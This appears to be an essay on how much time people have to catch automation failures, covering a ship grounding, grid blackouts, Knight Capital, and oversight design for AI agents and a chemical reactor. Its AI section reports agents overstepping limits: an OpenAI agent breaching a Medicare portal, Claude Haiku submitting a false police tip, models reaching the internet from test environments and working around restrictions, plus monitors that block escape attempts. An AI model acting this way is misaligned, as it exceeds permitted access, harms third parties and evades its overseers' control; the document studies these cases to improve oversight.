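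The ship drifted no faster at the end than at the beginning, but the failure became urgent because a shoal now lay in the ship's path. Only minutes passed between the sighting of white water and the grounding. In the open ocean, an error of 17 miles would have wasted a little fuel. The time available depended on where the hazards lay as well as on the size of the error, so an officer who watched only the instruments could not have known how much time was left. Until the last few minutes, a change of course would have put the failure right. The grounding injured nobody, but NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) estimates the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

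### Networks that lose their reserves

In an electricity grid, the loss of one line pushes its power onto the others. Suppose five identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, share a load of 360 megawatts, so each carries 72. If one fails, the other four carry 90 each, still within their rating. If a second fails, the remaining three have to carry 120 each and overload. The next failure leaves two lines with 180 each.

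Grid operators call a system "N-1 secure" if it can survive the loss of any one element. The system here is N-1 secure with five lines but not with four, even though each of the four is running within its limits. A display of line loads would therefore look acceptable when the system could no longer survive losing another line. To see the danger, operators have to calculate what would happen after the next loss.

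#### The silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to the control area of the utility FirstEnergy.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
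| 2:32 p.m. | A neighbouring utility telephones about a line that tripped and reconnected |
| 2:41 p.m. | The server running the alarm software fails |
| 2:54 p.m. | The backup server fails |
| 3:05 p.m. | A major line touches a tree and trips at 44 per cent of its rating |
| 3:32 p.m. | A second line touches a tree and trips at 88 per cent |
| 3:41 p.m. | A third line touches a tree and trips at 93 per cent of its emergency rating |
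| 3:42 p.m. | An operator tells the computer staff that the system is not updating |
| 4:06 p.m. | The Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins |
| 4:13 p.m. | More than 508 generating units have shut down |

The alarm software had stalled while processing an alarm. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages about both servers but did not tell the operators. At 3:08 the staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostic checks showed every process running, but the alarms stayed frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

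The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When the neighbouring utility called about the line, they had no matching alarm and did not pursue it. Pens on the wall charts were drawing flat lines because no new data reached them, and nobody appears to have reported it. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes. At 3:42 an operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick," making the detection delay 88 minutes.

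The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. But its software for predicting the effect of the next loss was out of normal service from 12:15 to 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade. An analyst had turned off the automatic runs to fix a problem, then forgot to turn them back on. Later the software failed because it lacked up-to-date information about a line elsewhere in Ohio.

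The Task Force's simulations match the pattern of the five lines. FirstEnergy's grid was N-1 secure until the first line tripped at 3:05, and the rules then gave the company 30 minutes to restore that security. For the next 26 minutes, no major line exceeded its normal rating. Losing the second line pushed the third to 120 per cent of its normal rating. Smaller lines began to trip at 3:39, about two minutes before the third line failed, and more tripped after it.

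Cutting off some customers on purpose would have relieved the lines, but the amount of load that had to be cut rose quickly. In the Task Force's model, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts in the Cleveland and Akron area before 3:41 would have prevented the loss of the Sammis-Star line. Just before that line tripped, the amount needed was 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand. The blackout eventually affected 61,800 megawatts of load.

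The operators had 24 minutes between recognising the computer problem and losing the Sammis-Star line. That may not have been enough time to disconnect as many customers as needed. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for such an emergency and could disconnect few customers by remote control, so staff would have had to go out and switch off the rest.

After the Sammis-Star line disconnected, people could do nothing useful. Protective relays across the region measured high current and low voltage and disconnected lines as if those lines had short circuits. Each disconnection moved more power onto other lines. The cascade took about seven minutes, and most of it happened in the last three.

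The alarm software was an automation failure by any definition. The relays were one only in the wide sense, because they worked as designed in conditions they could not distinguish from a short circuit. The overgrown trees, the forgotten setting at MISO and the missed telephone clues were not automation failures. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability organisation, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributed the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. That is a fair judgement about responsibility, because FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before and the company had no alarm to tell operators when the alarm system stopped. But the software failure still explains why the operators did not use the hour they had after the first line tripped.

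#### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 also followed a loss of reserves, in this case the capacity to hold the voltage down. Part of the power flow in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, does no useful work but affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report that a 49-member European panel published in March 2026. Between 12:03 and 12:22 p.m., power in the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. The grid then seemed to settle, with voltages within the normal range.

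At 12:32:00 the voltage began to climb. Large wind and solar plants were reducing their output, and their controls absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to output. A plant that halved its output therefore also halved the reactive power it absorbed, even if the voltage was already too high. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. As a result, even less reactive power was absorbed and the voltage rose further. By 12:33:18 another 1,655 megawatts had disconnected in the same way. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel's coordinator called this the "point of no return". Six seconds later the grid lost its last link to France.

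Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Staff switched the reactors by hand. They had disconnected some while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down and could not reconnect those in time.

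Automatic load shedding started as designed but did not help. It disconnects customers when generation falls short, but this also lightens the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

If automation failure has the wide meaning used here, the contributing factors divide as follows.

| Factor | Automation failure? |
|---|---|
| Protection at some plants disconnected them below the required voltage, or without a delay | Yes, the settings were wrong |
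| Wind and solar controls ignored the voltage | Yes, although they worked as Spanish rules required |
| Load shedding could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage | Yes, although it worked as designed |
| Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than required | Partly, since some used manufacturers' default settings, but the rules also set no penalty |
| Operators had to connect reactors by hand | No, nobody had automated the task |
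| Spain allowed normal voltages close to the level at which plants disconnect | No, this was a regulatory choice |

Unlike the operators in Ohio, those in Spain had working alarms and saw the oscillations. The slow phase lasted about half an hour if counted from the first large oscillation, or two hours if counted from the first significant voltage swings at 10:30. The fast phase lasted 84 seconds. Bialek's (2026) presentation on the blackout stressed that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. There were also older cues, since high voltage had repeatedly disconnected plants and customers in Spain before that day, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026).

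The companies involved disagree about responsibility, and the panel did not assign any. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), denies any breach that could have caused the blackout and points to the oscillations, the incorrect disconnections and the generators' poor voltage control. EPRI's review, paid for by the generator owners Iberdrola and Endesa, puts more weight on how the grid as a whole controlled its voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while heavier spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal connected to the rest of Europe.

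### The time before the collapse

| Case | Slow phase | Fast phase | Cues in the slow phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | A few minutes at most | The rest of four and a half minutes | Falling airspeed, turned control wheel |
| Air Transat 236 | About 95 minutes | 32 minutes, the last 19 without engines | Odd oil readings, missing fuel |
| Royal Majesty | About 34 hours | Minutes | "DR" on the display, Loran-C position |
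| North America, 2003 | 1 hour 52 minutes | 7 minutes | Telephone calls, flat charts |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 30 minutes | 84 seconds | Oscillations, voltage swings |

In all five cases, the harm was easy to prevent only during the slow phase. The Air Transat and China Airlines pilots saved their aircraft during the fast phase, but this took great skill and some luck. The grid operators had no chance to save the grid once the fast phase began.

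An average time scale hides the fast collapse at the end of a slow failure. In the 2003 blackout, almost two hours passed between the last alarm and the end of the cascade. When the Sammis-Star line tripped, 94 per cent of that time had passed, but only about 1 per cent of the eventual loss of supply had occurred. Anyone who estimated the remaining time from the damage so far would have expected to have days left.

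The same mistake can lead people to check too rarely, because an hourly check seems enough for a failure that takes two hours. In FirstEnergy's case, only an hour separated the first line's loss from the point of no return. If the company had needed 30 minutes to disconnect enough customers, someone would have had to notice the loss within 30 minutes, and an hourly check would have come too late half the time.

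Noticing the slow phase is also not enough if people do not know which reserve is running out. Spanish operators and automatic tools detected the oscillations, and the operators acted on them. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected the voltage. The measures that calmed the oscillations also used up part of the margin against high voltage, which the grid needed about ten minutes after the second oscillation ended.

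## AI agents that act in seconds and are found out months later

A software fault can also be harmless for days and then do great damage in minutes. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, that server started running a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

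The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the episode in a 2013 order against Knight. In about 45 minutes, the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second. If the loss grew steadily, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

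Staff could have found the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once the trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

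Exchanges use trading halts to give people time to respond. US exchanges now pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. They normally halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. If the index falls 20 per cent, they stop trading for the rest of the day.

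These halts slow a fast domain, but they are triggered by price moves, not by one firm's losses. The single-stock halts of 2012 required a move of 10 per cent within five minutes. Of the 154 stocks, the SEC counted only 37 in which Knight made most of the trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Exchanges later cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had swung especially far, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

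### Action, harm and discovery

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching the web, running code or filling in forms. Work done by agents is not clearly fast or slow, because each step usually takes seconds, but its effects may be reversible for days or not at all, and it may be months before anyone checks what the agent did.

These invented mistakes all take an agent a few seconds to make.

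| Agent's mistake | How long someone can undo it |
|---|---|
| Moves a meeting to the wrong day | Until people miss the meeting |
| Deletes a file from a system that keeps backups for 30 days | 30 days |
| Orders the wrong part for a machine | Until the supplier ships it, or later for a fee |
| Sends a confidential file to a stranger | Not at all, once the stranger has read it |

The deleted file can be restored only while its backup exists. An owner who reviews the agent's work every week will always find the mistake in time, but one who reviews it every 90 days will be too late two times in three.

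The harm can also spread after the agent has finished. In a security test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a software package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Taking a package down stops further downloads but doesn't repair the systems that have already run it.

### The Medicare portal

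In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date, Australian time | Event |
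|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, where it waited for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

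OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or passwords. The agent had read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no deleted data and no continuing access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the email, and also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The main complaint was the delay. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious that OpenAI had taken months to tell them.

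The action was over in about an hour, but the flaw it revealed in the portal stayed open into September. Staff could delete the test file and repair the portal, but nobody could undo the reading of non-public data. Finding the breach within an hour would not have changed that, though it would have let the agency repair the portal almost three months earlier, before anyone with worse intentions found the same flaw.

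### The false police tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

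The spam filter therefore prevented the harm, although nobody has explained why it caught this message. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have wasted hours of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip without consequence until someone acted on it, so early discovery could have mattered in this case.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and several other cases, some involving US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency. That judgement comes from the company responsible, but the police account of the tip supports it.

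### Detecting and reporting

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Delays in detecting and delays in reporting have different remedies, and the split between the two differed across the incidents.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the action to the company finding it | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| From finding it to reporting it | At least 29 days | 9 days |
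| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

If each company had reported what it found on the day it found it, the total delay would have fallen by about a third for Medicare but only a ninth for the tip. A legal deadline for reporting would therefore have helped Services Australia much more than the police, though it would not have shortened the weeks before either company knew.

Detection was slow partly because both companies were searching old records. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Anthropic has given more detail about its search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

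The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across this set in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it. That incident dated from January, so it had gone undetected for about seven months.

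Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working full-time would need about 4,500 years to check all 481 million and about 85 years to check the 9.2 million. People cannot check this many transcripts without automation, so how soon they learn of a failure depends on what the automated search looks for. The wider search found no other case as serious, but the first search had already shown that a search can miss a whole group of records.

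All of these incidents come from companies' own disclosures, so they exclude failures that nobody has found. Most come from testing and internal use, where the companies kept detailed records. A business that uses agents without keeping such records might never discover a similar failure.

### Intervening before an action takes effect

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a 2025 research seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of an AI system. Its test of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. An overseer needs enough understanding to see when to step in and enough control to do so effectively.

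The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone stops or corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks and leads to changes such as retraining the model. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

By this division, the searches that found the police tip and the Medicare breach were systemic oversight. They could prevent similar incidents, but they came too late to stop these two. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A person who receives a report on an agent's work two months later is in that position with regard to the original action.

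The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on oversight in real time. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says oversight can matter most at this stage, because a person can still review an output before it takes effect. This works only if the person has enough time to react and a display that helps them do so. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, since it may not detect that the case is unusual or may have no way of passing it on.

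An agent's action may take effect in less than a second unless someone deliberately adds a delay, but a program can sometimes intervene in that time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks in real time whether a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate without a deadline, much as an operator can after an automatic trip.

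Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that block an action. Monitoring after the event can be enough for a reversible action if the review comes soon enough, but only blocking can prevent the harm from an irreversible one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

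The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 does not say how quickly an overseer must be able to respond. It requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. On one reading, this already requires designers of fast agents to hold dangerous actions until someone has checked them, because a stop button is no use once the action is over. But a designer could argue that a good record and a working stop button are enough. The duty to let people reverse an output has a similar gap, because some outputs cannot be reversed.

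The article does require a check before action for one kind of system. If software identifies a person remotely from their face or another physical feature, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt.

Even once the rules apply, many agents may fall outside them. Article 14 covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes research into medical spending. The Act also exempts most testing before a product goes on sale, though not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers would find it hard to say whether an agent that unexpectedly reaches a real website is still only being tested. The Medicare breach and the police tip both happened outside the EU, but a similar case inside it would raise this question.

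### Warnings when a tool fails silently

Agents can also go wrong because they receive false information. Much of their work relies on tools, which are outside programs that look things up or carry out tasks. If a tool times out, the agent can detect the failure. But a tool, like the stuck level gauge, may also return bad data in the usual format, such as an old error page or a negative price, and the agent may take it as fact.

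In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested warnings for such failures. Their program learns rules from the results of normal runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a later result breaks a rule, the program attaches a note that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could use, but the agent can ignore the note.

In the main experiment, four models each attempted 80 difficult tasks in which a tool returned false data. Without warnings, they succeeded in 35 of the 320 attempts (10.9 per cent). With warnings, they succeeded in 90 (28.1 per cent) and still failed in 230. The warnings led to success in 62 attempts that had failed without them, and to failure in seven that had succeeded.

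The gain came from the list of other tools. When the researchers removed the list and left only the warning, the agents did no better than with no warning. Within the time budget, the warning reduced detection time, but this helped only when the note also reduced the time needed to decide what to do next. The collision avoidance system in aircraft works similarly when it tells pilots to climb instead of only pointing out the traffic.

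Detection was much weaker for faults that the learned rules did not cover. In another test, the researchers adapted faults from published accounts of real failures, and the monitor detected only about 46 per cent of them. On one model, it detected 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 that were hidden in plausible text. The warnings did not change how many of these tasks the agents completed.

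In that test, false values also carried through into later steps in about a fifth of the attempts where the researchers could trace them. About two thirds of those attempts still counted as completed, so someone who checked only whether the agent had finished the job would have missed the error.

False alarms limit what such a monitor can safely do by itself. In an audit on the harder tasks in the main benchmark, it caught 79.6 per cent of the false results and wrongly flagged 1.39 per cent of the good ones. At those rates, if one result in 1,000 is false, about one warning in 18 is genuine. The false alarms matter little if the agent can carry on after a warning, but a great deal if each warning stops the work until a person arrives.

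Panthi and Abdelfattah inserted the faults themselves and did not test the monitor with agents in real use. They also say their results do not establish safety for irreversible actions. The monitor checks a result after the tool has run, so it cannot reverse a payment the tool has already made. It would not have prevented the false police tip either, because the website worked normally and the agent supplied the false information.

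### Approval before irreversible actions

One way to deal with late discovery is to require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible, so that the review happens before any harm. A slow reviewer then only delays the work, unless waiting is itself dangerous, as it might be for an agent defending a network against an attack.

Limiting approval to irreversible actions also keeps the reviewer's workload manageable. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 33 hours a day, while checking only the irreversible ones would take 40 minutes. But the agent still has to wait for approval. If a ten-minute job includes three irreversible actions and the reviewer takes an average of 20 minutes to respond to each, the job takes 70 minutes. In a legal study quoted by the EDPS, Crootof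 and colleagues warn of systems combining people and algorithms in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed".

Approval is worth this delay only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. Suppose one irreversible action in 1,000 is a mistake that costs $50,000, and each approval costs $5 in staff time and delay. The expected loss is then $50 per action, so approval pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than one mistake in ten. If the same mistake cost only $200 because someone could reverse it, the expected loss would be 20 cents per action, and even a reviewer who caught every mistake would cost more than they saved.

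Catching one in ten mistakes may be harder than it sounds, because this reviewer would see a mistake only about once in 50 working days and would approve nearly everything in between. The experiments on watching reliable machines suggest that the reviewer's attention would suffer. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. Requiring a signature then delays the action but gives little protection against mistakes.

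A second AI model could review actions more quickly, though the evidence for this is mixed. In a comparison by Panthi and Abdelfattah, an AI reviewer that checked each tool call in advance raised task completion by 3.75 percentage points, which could have been chance, while the warnings raised it by 15 points. The reviewer made the agents about six times as expensive to run, while the warnings added 7 per cent to the cost. The researchers had adapted the reviewer from another team's design, and a better-tuned one might do more. The experiment also measured completed tasks rather than dangerous actions prevented.

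Deciding in advance which actions need approval may be the hardest part. Anthropic's instructions for the task that produced the police tip ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, perhaps because most forms are harmless. A list of irreversible actions that covered only payments and deletions would also have missed the Medicare breach, which involved reading data. That is irreversible even though it changes nothing on the server.

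An approval rule also has to work on an agent that is looking for a way to finish its task. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that decides when to ask for approval may not ask, so software outside the agent has to hold the action until it gets an answer. That software needs a rule broad enough to cover an ordinary-looking web form without stopping the agent at every form.

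## Designing oversight to fit the time available

A designer can use the time budget to decide what kind of oversight a system needs before it is built. The designer lists the possible failures, estimates the time available to correct each one in the worst state of the process, measures how long people take to respond, compares the two times, and chooses a safeguard.

Suppose a company wants to automate a chemical reactor. A stirred vessel holds 6 tonnes at the start, and a reactive liquid flows in at 1 tonne an hour for four hours, bringing the total to 10 tonnes. The reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat, which a cooling jacket removes. The temperature normally stays between 80 and 86 degrees Celsius. At 110 degrees the mixture starts to decompose and may burst the vessel. The automation controls the feed and the cooling, and one operator supervises this reactor and two other units.

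### Failures and the time they leave

The list of failures should start from what the automation has to achieve, because a list of parts that can break would leave out systemic failures. These are three of the reactor's failures.

| Failure | What the operator sees | Time to act in the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling valve sticks shut | Rising temperature | 6 minutes |
| The stirrer comes loose but its motor keeps running | Motor light on, temperature steady or falling | Just under 10 minutes, after which stirring again would be dangerous |
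| The feed meter reads 10 per cent low | Normal readings | About 4 hours, until the batch goes into a shared storage tank |

The first estimate depends heavily on when the valve sticks. Each tonne of the mixture absorbs 2 megajoules for every degree it warms, so without cooling the temperature rises by 2.5 degrees a minute at the start of a batch, when the vessel holds less, and by 1.5 at the end. At the faster rate, the mixture goes from 86 degrees to 110 in 9.6 minutes.

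The operator has less time than that because the vessel always contains about 60 kilograms of unreacted feed. At the start of a batch, this feed would warm the mixture by another 9 degrees after the flow stopped. The operator must therefore stop the feed before the mixture reaches 101 degrees, which leaves six minutes. A designer who considered only the end of the batch would have calculated more than 12 minutes.

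When the stirrer is loose, the feed collects in a layer and barely reacts, so the vessel seems calm. After just under ten minutes, the layer weighs 160 kilograms. If someone gets the stirrer working again, the whole layer can react at once and heat the mixture past 110 degrees.

### Measuring the time people need

The company should stage unannounced failures to find out how long operators take to respond. It could use a simulator, or run the real equipment with a harmless liquid. Some drills should take place at night, and some while the operator is busy with another unit.

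Timing should start when the failure starts, even if no alarm has sounded. Inagaki (2001), in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, cites an analysis of 169 errors in pilots' awareness of their situation, taken from incidents between 1986 and 1992. In 80 per cent of these errors, the pilot failed to notice that something was wrong; in 17 per cent, the pilot failed to identify the cause; and in 3 per cent, the pilot failed to foresee what would happen next. A drill that begins with an alarm leaves out the stage at which most of these errors occurred.

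Suppose the company stages 30 losses of cooling. Half the operators stop the feed within five minutes, eight take longer than six, and the slowest takes 14. At the start of a batch, when the feed must be stopped within six minutes, the typical operator would have a minute to spare, but 27 per cent would be too late.

Better drill results would still be limited evidence. If the chance of a late response is p, the chance that nobody is late in n independent drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. Thirty drills without a late response would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about one operator in ten is late. To show that fewer than one in 100 is late, the company would need 299 such drills. Drills can therefore support the tenfold risk reduction that companies often claim for an alarm response, but not much more.

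### When people cannot respond in time

Before assigning a person to monitor automation, the designer should ask whether anyone could recognise a failure from the information on display and correct it in time. If not, the monitor adds no safety and only gives the company someone to blame, because the law may hold the monitor responsible for what the automation does.

Oversight of aircraft engines is more realistic about what pilots can do. They cannot take over from an engine's digital controller in flight, so regulators examine with particular care whether the controller can work without pilots. The pilots' main safeguard is to refuse to take off if something seems wrong.

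For the reactor, the best protection against a loss of cooling is an automatic trip that closes a separate feed valve at 92 degrees. If the reactor is at 86 degrees when the cooling valve sticks at the start of a batch, it reaches 92 degrees 2.4 minutes later. If the feed valve takes ten seconds to close, the temperature peaks at about 101 degrees. The trip needs its own sensor, logic and power supply.

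The company could also slow the process by halving the feed rate. This would halve both the heat and the amount of unreacted feed, extending the time to act from 6 minutes to 15.6. All 30 operators in the drills would then have acted in time, but each batch would take eight hours instead of four.

Leaving the job to people helps only if the automation creates the hazard. It would not help here, because the cooling valve could stick just as easily under manual control. If the company can neither protect the process nor slow it down enough, it should not run the process.

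### Narrow margins

A margin is narrow if most people would respond in time but slower people would not. In that case, people need an alert they cannot easily miss and a response they have practised. For example, the ground-proximity system on modern airliners issues a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with terrain and a stronger warning at 20 to 30 seconds (Inagaki, 2005, *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*).

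Frequent false alarms make an alert much less useful. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. Early ground-proximity systems gave so many false alarms that some crews ignored them and some airlines declined to install them. Yet Inagaki reports that the few per cent of airlines without the system had about 30 per cent of the accidents in which a sound aircraft flew into the ground or water. Those airlines may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that even a flawed alert can be worth having.

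Training should also cover what to do when nobody can tell whether an alert is genuine. In a probability analysis with Parasuraman, Inagaki compared treating a doubtful alert as true with treating it as false. Pilots should obey a ground warning, because a needless climb does little harm and hesitation may be fatal. For an engine warning during take-off, Inagaki recommended assuming the alert is false and continuing, since the aircraft may pass V1 while the pilot hesitates.

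The analysis did not always favour obeying mid-air collision alerts, because leaving the assigned path in crowded airspace can create new conflicts. Inagaki called for more study of that case. After the Überlingen collision a year later, the international rule required pilots to obey the alerts. A good default therefore depends on what other people will do as well as on the odds that the alert is true.

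In the reactor, an alarm at 89 degrees would leave the operator between 1.2 and 2 minutes to restore the cooling before the trip shuts the reactor down. If the operator does not restore it in time, the company loses some production, but the trip still protects the vessel.

### Wide margins

When there is plenty of time to act, most of the effort should go into noticing the failure. An error in the feed meter can't be detected from its own readings, so the company needs an independent measurement, such as a scale under the feed tank. If the meter reads 10 per cent low, the tank loses 1.11 tonnes for every tonne the meter records. An alarm that sounds when the two totals differ by 50 kilograms would detect the fault after 27 minutes, early enough for a chemist to adjust the recipe.

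An energy balance can reveal the loose stirrer. The feed should release 500 kilowatts, and the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water show how much heat is leaving. If only 100 kilowatts leaves while the temperature stays steady, the missing 400 kilowatts means about 13 kilograms of unreacted feed is collecting every minute. An automatic stop at 40 kilograms would act after three minutes, well before the layer becomes dangerous. The failure develops too quickly to rely on an operator reading the balance.

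Trend displays help with slower changes by showing where a variable is heading. Inagaki describes screens in reactor control rooms that plot predicted values alongside past ones. A prediction based on a faulty sensor will be wrong, so a trend display needs an independent measurement as well. People need to make scheduled checks for faults that no instrument reveals, at intervals set by the calculations given earlier.

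Another safeguard is a hold point, where work stops until someone confirms that it is safe to continue. The finished batch can wait in the vessel, so the company could require an operator to check the scale reading against the recipe before releasing the batch to the shared tank. The stirrer also needs a hold point, with a lock that prevents a restart after a failure until a chemist has worked out how much unreacted feed the vessel contains.

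A hold point is of little use if the person simply accepts what the automation reports. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe an experiment in which people managing faults in a simulated life-support system followed the automation's wrong advice about half the times they could have. The reactor operator should therefore enter the scale reading before the screen shows the meter's total.

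The choice of safeguard depends on whether people can undo the harm as well as on the time margin.

| Time margin | If people can undo the harm | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Automatic correction, or a record that lets people repair the damage later | Independent automatic protection, a slower process, or no process |
| Narrow | Strong alert and practised response | The same, with automatic action if nobody responds in time |
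| Wide | Independent measurements, trend displays and scheduled checks | The same, with a hold point before the irreversible step |

Each failure needs its own row, even within a single reactor. After choosing the safeguards, the designer should add the ways those safeguards could fail to the list and repeat the steps.

### Who may stop the process

Some designers believe that a person must always have the final say over automation. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, this rules out everything above level 5. The table applies the middle of the scale to the reactor's feed valve. Inagaki and colleagues added level 6.5 so that automatic actions in an emergency would surprise people less.

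| Level | What happens when the reactor gets too hot |
|---|---|
| 4 | The computer recommends closing the feed valve |
| 5 | It closes the valve if the operator approves |
| 6 | It closes the valve unless the operator objects within a set time |
| 6.5 | It announces that it will close the valve, then does so |
| 7 | It closes the valve, then informs the operator |

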